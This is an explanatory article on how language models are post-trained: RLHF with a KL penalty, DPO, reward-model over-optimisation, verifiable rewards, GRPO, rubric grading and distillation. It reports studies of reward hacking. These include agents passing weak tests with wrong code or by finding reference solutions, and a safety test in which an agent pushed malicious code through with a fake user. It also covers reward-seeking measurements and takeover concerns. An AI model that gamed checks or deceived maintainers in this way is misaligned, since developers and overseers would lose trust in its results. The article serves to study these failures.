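At the start of the library example, the penalty is zero and the average reward is 0.6. Assertions earn 0.9 more than the average and "I don't know" earns 0.6 less, so assertions become more common. As they do, the penalty reduces what they earn, while "I don't know", now rarer than under the reference model, earns a bonus. At the optimum, each of the three answers earns 1.08 after the penalty or bonus, so shifting probability between them gains nothing.

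The odds stay at 3 to 1 at the optimum, but actual training may not reach it and could leave the odds worse for the true answer. Because the policy writes the false answer three times as often as the true one, early updates can strengthen the false answer more and push the odds above 3 to 1 before the KL penalty pulls them back. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulations with eight very small language models ended with almost no variety and far from the target distribution, although the same family of models included policies much closer to it.

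Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the rearranged formula

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. That leaves a loss containing only the policy and the reference model:

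$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with β ln(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Developers can minimise it directly on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in supervised fine-tuning. If 82% of raters choose the assertion over "I don't know", the loss is lowest when the bracket equals 1.5. With β at 0.5, this multiplies the odds of an assertion by 20, as before. If raters are evenly split between the true and the false time, the loss is lowest when the odds between those two stay unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO removes the separate reward model but uses the same comparisons, with whatever errors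 the raters missed.

Best-of-N selection does not train the policy. The reference model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. With N = 5 in the library example, the user gets "I don't know" only when all five answers are abstentions, which happens 0.6⁵ or 8% of the time. If ties are broken at random, 69% of the selected answers are false, 23% are true and 8% are abstentions, almost the same as the optimum at β = 0.5. The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N, gives 0.81 nats here, but the actual divergence is 0.61 nats because two kinds of answer tie for the top score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives other cases in which the formula is far from the actual divergence.

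### Over-optimisation

Equal scores leave the odds between two answers unchanged, but a small difference unrelated to quality can change them greatly. The slight preference for jargon in reward models' training data corresponded to a gap of about 0.18 points. At the optimum, that gap multiplies the odds of the answer with jargon by 1.4 when β = 0.5, by 6 when β = 0.1, and by about 8,000 when β = 0.02. The same holds for any trait that goes with higher scores, including agreement with the user. Published values of β are often near or below the low end of this range, but training usually stops long before the policy reaches the optimum.

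Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy chases an imperfect reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed at first, reached a peak and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

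$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the penalty. They fitted the best-of-N curve to values of N up to 1,000, and it still fit at 60,000, or about 10 nats. Proxies with more parameters or more data allowed a higher peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Larger policies didn't over-optimise more than smaller ones. Because the gold model was also a predictor of preferences, the falling curve shows a loss of predicted approval and doesn't measure accuracy. If raters can't recognise a false answer, the approval score may keep rising as accuracy falls.

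In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward required four times the divergence. They proposed that this happens because, near the starting point, reward grows in proportion to the change in the policy, while the divergence grows with the square of that change. They speculated that in this linear region, training might bring out behaviour the model already has rather than teach it new skills.

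The researchers looked for over-optimisation by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. A policy trained on one model's scores at first did equally well with both, but later the other model gave it lower scores. Some of their early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. They blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

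Later work has largely confirmed the square root and explained more of it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that it is an upper limit on the gain in reward, provided that extreme scores are rare enough under the reference model. Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data. For M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they proved under simplifying assumptions that

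$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is now the spread of true rewards among answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain the information needed to find better answers. And the logarithm grows very slowly. In their experiments a reward model with 70 billion parameters played the gold model, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The square root of ln M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They tested best-of-N and a simulated version of the optimum, but didn't train policies or use human judgements. For questions like the library's hours, p must be tiny, since a comparison about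 one library tells the reward model next to nothing about another.

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments are used in place of the gold score.

Researchers disagree more about the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which took less than 0.1 points off the reward at the divergences they saw. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

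Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a clear benefit from using a penalty. They trained models on a reward model's scores and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the models' answers with a fixed set. A 3-billion-parameter model won 26.3% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning, 44.2% after training without a penalty, and 52.8% after training with one. They stopped the runs early, so in their setting the penalty gave a benefit that early stopping alone did not. Their own alternative to the penalty, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the score, reached 59.2%.

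A second experiment by the same group measured accuracy directly. A small language model, given the correct solutions, graded answers to school maths problems. The policy's accuracy on the test problems fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty. The researchers saw policies fill their answers with brackets and stray formatting tags that earned high grades from the grading model.

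When a program checks the answers, many recent recipes omit the KL penalty so that the policy can move further, although *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites work that finds carefully designed KL terms still help. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that even without the penalty, the policy tends to stay near the reference model, because training starts there and rarely runs to convergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, since it limits the damage a wrong reward can do without correcting the reward. In the library example, no value of β makes the true answer more common than the false one.

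A better reward model is the obvious remedy, but the model with the higher benchmark score may not be the better one to train with. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with a gold model, which had learned from Reddit votes, than judges that answered at once. Yet when the researchers trained policies on the verdicts, the judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 on a chess-style rating scale and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with the other judge reached 961. These ratings came from the gold model, and a smaller check with a different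 judge was inconclusive. Creative writing is also very different from questions of fact. Still, the result suggests caution about reward models' factuality scores on RewardBench 2, which come from a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

New human judgements address that difficulty more directly. Bai and colleagues repeatedly collected comparisons on their latest policies, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose data included these newer comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such retraining slows over-optimisation but that its benefit shrinks with each round. New comparisons can correct a reward model that has come to score jargon or brackets too highly, because raters can see those features in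 the responses.

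## Rewards given by programs and by other models

A reward model has no access to the sources a rater consults, but a program that has a library's opening hours can score every answer against them. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used automated rewards. Some come from programs like this, and others come from language models that may have no more information than the policy.

| Reward | Input | Check | Output | Information the policy may lack |
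|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | A question and a reply | Does the final answer match the stored one? | 1 or 0 | The stored answer |
| Unit tests | A computer program | Does it return the expected results? | 1 or 0, or the share of tests passed | The expected results, and what the code does when it runs |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | Does every step follow from the rules? | Accept or reject | Whether any step fails |
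| AI feedback | A prompt, two answers and written principles | Which answer does a language model think fits the principles better? | A preference | Whatever else the grader model has learned |
| Rubric | A prompt, an answer and a list of criteria | Which criteria does a language model think the answer meets? | A score from 0 to 1 | Facts written into the rubric |

### Programs that check answers

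Lambert gives a maths example and a coding example in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*. In the maths example, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its working and puts the final answer in a marked box. A short program finds the box and gives a reward of 1 if it contains 77 and 0 if it doesn't. In the coding example, the model has to write a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number. A program runs the model's code and gives a reward of 1 if fib(0), fib(1) and fib(10) return 0, 1 and 55.

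A proof checker such as Lean doesn't need a stored solution. It takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. It can't check whether the formal theorem matches the intended question.

Lambert belonged to the group that named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The group first considered calling the rewards "ground truth", but a coding task can have many correct solutions, and a solution can pass the tests even if nobody has written it down before. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use the method successfully, and other developers soon followed.

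In the library example, the reference model gave the true time in only 10% of its answers, and the optimum with raters who couldn't check was 70% false answers. Checking against a stored answer changes this result. If the true answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the optimum at β = 0.5 is 45% true answers, 18% false answers and 37% abstentions. At β = 0.1, it is more than 99.9% true answers. But because false answers and abstentions earn the same reward, the ratio of false answers to abstentions stays at 1 to 2, as in the reference model.

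### One group of answers in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train on these rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it for its DeepSeekMath model. PPO needs an additional network to estimate what the policy usually earns on a prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward, μ. An answer's advantage is the distance of its reward r from that average, in standard deviations:

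$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

For each token t of answer i, the update then calculates

$$\min\!\Big(\hat{A}_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ \hat{A}_i\,\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\Big)$$

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. It averages this quantity over the tokens of each answer, then over the G answers, and adjusts the policy to increase the result. The clip limits each update, as in PPO. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% brings no further gain. The standard version also includes a KL penalty, as Lambert notes.

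Suppose the policy answers one question eight times. Two answers are right, three are wrong and three are "I don't know". *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual reward, which is 1 if an answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The average is therefore 2/8, or 0.25, and

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433$$

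$$\text{right: } \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad\qquad \text{wrong or "I don't know": } \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this form of the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54.

The update penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error. In practice, abstention may even become less likely faster than any particular error does. The three abstentions probably use much the same words, so the update lowers the probability of one sentence three times, while it lowers the probability of three different wrong answers only once each.

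A lucky guess has a larger effect. If the policy abstains seven times and guesses correctly once, the guess has an advantage of about +2.65 and each abstention has one of about −0.38. More generally, Lambert writes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If all eight answers earn 0, every advantage is zero, so a policy that always abstains on a question is not trained to stop until it happens to guess correctly.

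### What a right answer leaves unchecked

The program checks that the total is 77 but doesn't check the working. A model could list 9 and 15 as primes instead of 11 and 13 and still earn full marks, because both pairs add up to 24. It could also falsely remark that 77 is prime without losing marks. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the update would make the false remark more likely along with the correct total.

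Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning, so the training should favour it on average. But a side claim that doesn't affect the final answer earns the same reward whether it is true or false.

Most factual prose has no final answer for a program to extract. Lambert contrasts the sum of primes with a request to explain opportunity cost, where a good reply can take many forms and somebody has to judge its clarity, accuracy and completeness. A short history of a town might contain thirty claims. To check it, a program would have to separate the claims, find a source for each and decide whether the source supports it. The last step usually requires a person or another language model.

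Answers to short factual questions are easier to check, since a program can look for "Bartholdi" when the question is who designed the Statue of Liberty. But someone has to collect the questions and answers. Learning one fact also rarely helps a model with the next, whereas practice at adding primes can help it add other numbers.

### Grading by another model

Language models can grade answers that programs can't. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model chooses which of two answers better fits a written principle. These choices replace human comparisons as training data for a reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the principles as a fixed set that applied to every task. Anthropic used the method to make models less harmful. It suits that purpose because a grader can often see from the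 text alone that an answer is insulting or dangerous. But the principles don't supply the facts needed to check a claim such as a library's opening hours.

AI feedback has since spread well beyond that use. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says that much of the comparison data for reward models now comes from AI. If the grader model rates confident answers higher, the reward model learns to do the same, as it would from human raters.

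A grader model can detect an error if it is larger than the policy, has sources to consult or happens to have learned the relevant fact. A grader that is a copy of the policy has no additional facts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems, using their own verdicts as the reward and giving them no access to the solutions. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Even when Zhou required graders from three model families to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

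Zhou's experiment suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning, which left most of their answers wrong. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small for a model that solves nearly every problem. Zhou also tested a reward designed to keep the displayed answer from influencing the graders' judgments. The graders accepted no wrong answers during training with this reward.

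### Rubrics

A rubric gives the grader specific things to look for. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version, each criterion k has a weight w, and g is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A rubric for the library question might have three criteria:

- the answer says whether and when the library opens on Sundays (+5)
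- it suggests confirming with the library (+2)
- it gives incorrect hours (−3)

Suppose the library is closed and the model replies "10 a.m. to 4 p.m., but call to confirm." A grader without the true hours misses the error and awards (5 + 2 + 3)/10, or 1. If the rubric includes the true hours, the grader can catch the error, and the score falls to 0.7. "I don't know, but you could call them" earns only 0.5. So even a rubric that supplies a fact the policy lacks can reward a false answer more than an abstention, unless the penalty for wrong hours exceeds the credit for giving hours at all.

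Real rubrics can be more lopsided than this. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a topic or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria about correctness or about leaving something out.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals during training, they took the criteria on which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured how often three leading models all rejected that credit. The rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 28% with the strong one. The most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion.

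Using a strong grader didn't fix the problems caused by what the rubric left out. When the three checkers compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the checkers were themselves language models and the researchers ran each setting only once, but all three checkers agreed on the direction of the changes.

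Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a grader. They added 0.5 to an answer's score if it contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the modified scores. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while the quality of its answers stalled or fell. Its score on a test of health questions was 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary grader, but 36.1 after training with the grader that rewarded self-praise. The planted bonus was large, so these results don't show how often ordinary graders cause such damage. Models picked up a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. This is worrying for factual accuracy because confident wording often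 accompanies correct answers.

### How models game tests

Programs can also reward wrong answers. A function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1, and 55 for everything else passes all three of Lambert's Fibonacci tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, where at least a quarter of the audited tasks accepted a wrong solution.

To measure how such tests affect training, Zhang then trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with a stricter set (about 105 per task). The original tests rewarded 2,821 answers that the stricter set rejected, and Zhang confirmed that the code was wrong in 47.6% of these. Yet on new tasks the two versions scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

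The share of wrongly rewarded answers didn't grow during training, and the model had made the same mistakes before training. This is roughly what the formula for the optimum predicts, since a wrong program that always passes gets the same score as a right one. The result covers small models trained on short tasks for 400 steps, and Zhang doesn't generalize beyond that.

Larger models that work as agents, running commands and editing files over many steps, have more ways to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 agent tasks. The researchers asked three leading models to pass the tasks by cheating, without showing them the checking code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. This measures how many tasks have a weakness, and is only weak evidence of how often a model would exploit one unprompted.

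In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for unprompted cheating in 3,810 agent runs that had passed their tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, confirmed cheating rose from 24% of passed tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Often the agent had found the reference solution in the project's version history. The rate dropped to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The test set-ups differed between models, so the cause of the rise or the fall is unclear from these figures.

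These were evaluations, but a training task with a similar weakness would reward the cheating. Luo and colleagues cite a DeepSeek report that agents looked for answers through unintended routes during the company's own reinforcement learning runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited weaknesses in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning made exploitation more common, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

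### When the check is sound

Lambert's lecture describes learned rewards as proxies and verifiable rewards as exact. That is fair for the sum of primes, which has one correct answer, but not for the three Fibonacci tests, which an incorrect program could pass. When the check is sound, though, persuasive writing can't raise the reward as it can with human approval. An answer of 76 is marked wrong if the sum is 77, however confident it sounds, and a program that crashes earns nothing, however well its author describes it.

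Developers can also find and repair a faulty check. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that agents tried to cheat at least once in 13.8% of 1,300 long coding runs. In 132 runs, the agent submitted work that clearly bypassed the check. The researchers had screened the tasks in advance, blocked some ways of cheating during the runs and, for some tasks, had another model inspect the result. Together these measures caught all 132, and no cheat identified by the audit earned a reward.

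Luo and colleagues repaired tasks in three case studies. Blocking the route an agent had used to reach a solution wasn't always enough, because the same solution could be available elsewhere. After the final repairs, none of the new attempts reached the protected solutions, and the reviewers judged every pass legitimate. When a rater believes a fluent falsehood, the mistake is harder to correct this way, because nothing fails when the rater approves the falsehood.

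### High scores and real help

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton expressed concern there that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano said that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He described a safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and then used a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a remark from the lectures that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

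The training objective rewards high scores, but this doesn't establish whether models come to pursue the score itself. That is hard to test, because a model that pursues a high score behaves like one that pursues helpfulness whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

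The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% if they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So on this task, the model's beliefs about the grader affected its behavior much more later in training. The trend varied between tasks, and the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they support part of Christiano's concern.

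A model that pursues the score has to get the answer right wherever a sound check applies, but the score gives it no reason to be accurate in prose that nobody grades. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and repairs to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to keep a superintelligent system under control.

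## Whether human feedback is still the last training step

People often describe RLHF as the standard final step in making a chatbot. That was true of InstructGPT in 2022, but developers have since added stages and changed their order. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, traced these changes. Their survey and the developers' own technical reports give the following last stages:

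| Model | Last stage | Training signal in that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (July 2024) | DPO, in the last of six rounds | Human comparisons |
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | Reinforcement learning | Programs that check answers |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Reinforcement learning | Programs, joined near the end by reward models |
| Olmo 3 (December 2025) | Reinforcement learning | Verifiable rewards, extended to general chat |
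| MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026) | Copying specialist models | The specialists' token probabilities, plus a reward for results |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | Copying its own earlier versions | Those versions' token probabilities |
| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | Copying more than ten specialists | The specialists' token probabilities |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | Second round of copying specialists | The specialists' token probabilities |
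| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | Reinforcement learning | Not specified in the survey |

### From human comparisons to checked answers

Of these models, Meta's Llama 3 comes closest to the usual description. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta went through the same cycle six times. Annotators compared answers from two models, recorded how strongly they preferred one, and sometimes edited the better answer to improve it. Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons. The latest chat model then wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Meta trained a pretrained model to imitate the selected answers and other data, then used DPO to train it on the newest comparisons.

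Llama 3's training ended with human feedback but not reinforcement learning, since Meta used the reward model only to choose examples for Llama 3 to imitate. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing and worked better, especially at following instructions.

Four months later, in *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI added a final stage after imitation and DPO. In this stage, the model was rewarded when programs verified that it had solved a maths problem or followed a precise instruction. People had little part even in the DPO stage, because GPT-4o labelled the preferences.

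The scores of the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, show how differently the stages affected it:

| Test | After imitation | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (a language model compares chat answers) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Preference training greatly improved the model's scores from the judge, and training with checked answers improved its maths scores, but the share of factual questions it answered correctly hardly changed. PopQA counts only correct answers, so these scores can't show whether the model became more or less likely to guess.

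In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) added preference rewards at the end of the model's training. They first trained it on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and then had it imitate selected outputs together with data on writing and other tasks. A second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. In this stage, programs checked answers in maths, coding and logic, and the researchers used preference rewards only in the final 400 steps. They had found that more training on these rewards could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

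The preferences for helpfulness came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3. It judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. They also kept the winning and losing answers about the same length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour longer answers.

During this last stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. Both tests use a language model as judge. Part of the ArenaHard gain may come from the training data, because DeepSeek-V3 had made the judgements in that data using ArenaHard's prompt format. On short factual questions, R1's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 30.1% on SimpleQA, which is in English, but fell from 66.9% to 63.7% on a Chinese counterpart. Since the stage combined several rewards, these figures don't show what the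 preference rewards did on their own.

Alibaba's Qwen team used a similar order. According to walkinglabs' *A Full View of Industrial Post-Training Practice* (2026), the team first trained QwQ-32B on maths and code with automatic checks, then ran a small number of steps with a general reward model and some rule-based checks. The team also finished Qwen3's training with reinforcement learning on general tasks.

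The Allen Institute's next family of models also finished training with reinforcement learning that used programs to check answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes using imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning for both the version that reasons at length and the one that answers directly. The team extended the last stage to code and general chat, which included some prompts whose answers no program can fully check. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, Lambert reports, this stage took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, and the model was still improving when the team had to stop.

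### Copying specialist models

Training a model in one skill can undo its progress in another, a problem the Chinese company Z.ai encountered with GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026) describes separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, for work as an agent, and for general conversation. In the general stage, Z.ai combined fixed rules, reward models and language-model graders to reduce factual errors and hallucinations and make answers more empathetic. It also used human-written answers to steer the style away from verbose, formulaic prose.

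Lambert and Timbers list this general stage last, accompanied by copying between stages, but Z.ai describes the copying as the final stage. Training for one goal after another had weakened the model's earlier skills, so Z.ai used earlier versions of the model as teachers to recover them.

Copying of this kind is called distillation. A student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. In on-policy distillation, the student does this on answers it has written itself, so it learns how the teacher would continue from the student's own wording and mistakes. Xiaomi introduced a version with several specialist teachers for its model MiMo-V2-Flash. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure, which they call multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

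1. Supervised fine-tuning turns a base model into a general assistant.
2. Separate copies of this assistant go through reinforcement learning, each in one field and with a reward suited to it. A maths specialist trains on checked answers, for example, and a software specialist on tasks in which it can run code. The finished specialists become the teachers and don't change any more.
3. The student starts as another copy of the general assistant. It receives a prompt and writes an answer.
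4. The system sends the answer to the teacher for that field. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own, but calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at each point in the student's answer.
5. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new prompts.

Let h_t be the prompt and everything the student has written before position t, and let π_T be the teacher. The loss at that position is the reverse KL divergence,

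$$\ell_t = \sum_v \pi(v \mid h_t)\,\ln\frac{\pi(v \mid h_t)}{\pi_T(v \mid h_t)}$$

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. A cheaper version looks only at the token y_t that the student actually wrote, and gives it the advantage

$$\hat{A}_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t) - \ln \pi(y_t \mid h_t)$$

This replaces the advantage in an algorithm such as GRPO. It is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if lower. Each token gets its own signal, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same one.

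In the library example, training on raters who couldn't check the hours raised assertions from 40% to 93% of answers. Suppose the resulting policy becomes the teacher, the original reference model is the student, and the first token determines whether an answer asserts a time or abstains. A token that begins "I don't know" has an advantage of ln(0.07/0.60), or about −2.15, and one that begins an assertion has an advantage of ln(0.93/0.40), or about +0.84. The student shifts towards assertions until they make up 93% of its answers too, at which point both advantages are zero. Three-quarters of its assertions are still false, because the same proportion of the teacher's are false.

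The student in this example learned the behaviour that raters' preferences had trained into the teacher, although no grader scored the student. The KL-penalised reinforcement learning objective falls in proportion to the policy's reverse KL divergence from the optimal policy, π\*. If the teacher is π\*, copying it therefore maximises the reward the teacher was trained on, minus the KL penalty. Real training only approximates this, since teachers stop short of the optimum and often train without a KL penalty. But a training step that uses no reward can still pass on behaviour that earlier rewards favoured, including errors that raters missed.

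Several recipes leave rewards out of the last step. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training seven specialists and then switching off the automatic grading so that no reward could enter the student's objective. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the student's only objective is to minimize its divergence from one of twelve teachers. By contrast, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that Xiaomi by default adds a second advantage term based on the task's outcome, so the student learns from both its teacher and a reward.

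Developers also differ in how they measure the divergence. Reverse KL mainly penalises a student for choosing tokens that have low probability under the teacher, so a student that can't match the teacher exactly tends to concentrate on the teacher's most probable continuations. Forward KL, which *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses with four teachers, averages over the teacher's distribution instead, so it penalises the student more for giving low probability to continuations that are likely under the teacher. DeepSeek calculates reverse KL over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens because single-token estimates were noisy and often made training unstable.

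Ma and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives, using a 30-billion-parameter model and specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering. On their scale, 0 is the student's starting level and 1 is the specialists' level. Distillation reached 0.94, and reinforcement learning on all three fields at once reached 0.88. Training on one field after another reached 0.78, and the model's maths got worse while it was learning software engineering. Averaging the specialists' parameters gave 0.33. The experiment shows that the student keeps its teachers' skills in these three fields, but none of the tests measured factual recall or hallucination.

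The method works best when teacher and student are closely related. Ma and colleagues found that teachers trained from the same starting model as the student were critical for stable training. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) gives a related reason: when the two models favour different next tokens, the student has difficulty using the teacher's guidance.

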